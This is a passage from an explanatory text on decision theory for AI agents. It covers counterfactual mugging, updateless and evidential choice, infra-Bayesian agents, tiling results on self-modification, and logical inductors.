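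In the mugging, let the hypotheses be "odd" and "even", and let the fallback be refusing, which yields 0 under both. Paying would gain 10,000 under "even" but lose 100 under "odd", so the agent refuses because paying is worse than the fallback under "odd". Suppose we add a second mugging with the parities reversed. Paying in both yields 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 whichever parity is true, which beats the fallback under both hypotheses. Rejecting policies that do worse than the fallback under any hypothesis seems a sensible limit on how much an agent should sacrifice for possibilities it has ruled out, but the result depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. If "odd" and "even" belong to a single hypothesis, the agent pays in the original mugging too.

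Other recent work avoids the logical problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that is uncertain which universe it is in and which policy it is running. The agent can therefore treat its own act as evidence about what similar agents will do, without supposing false mathematics. But it chooses by conditioning on each act, as evidential decision theory does, so it would presumably refuse to pay once it knew the digit was odd. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent that compares whole policies by their worst-case expected reward. This agent can be used when a predictor responds to its policy, but it is uncertain about its environment, not about mathematics.

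Demski and colleagues prove that, under several further assumptions, an updateless agent that chooses one act at a time also never strictly prefers to modify itself. Choosing this way is more realistic than choosing a whole policy at once. One assumption is that the agent never underestimates how good its best later act will be, even if it doesn't know which act that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to remove this assumption, in one version by requiring the agent to explore its environment.

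Extending the result to logical uncertainty requires a definition of what an agent observes when it calculates. Thinking can change many credences at once without producing any new fact, so Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire list of credences as the observation. But an updateless agent has to assign a probability to each observation it might make, and a sentence stating all of a logical inductor's credences is far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its credences to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, this inductor would support an updateless theory, but they have not proved it.
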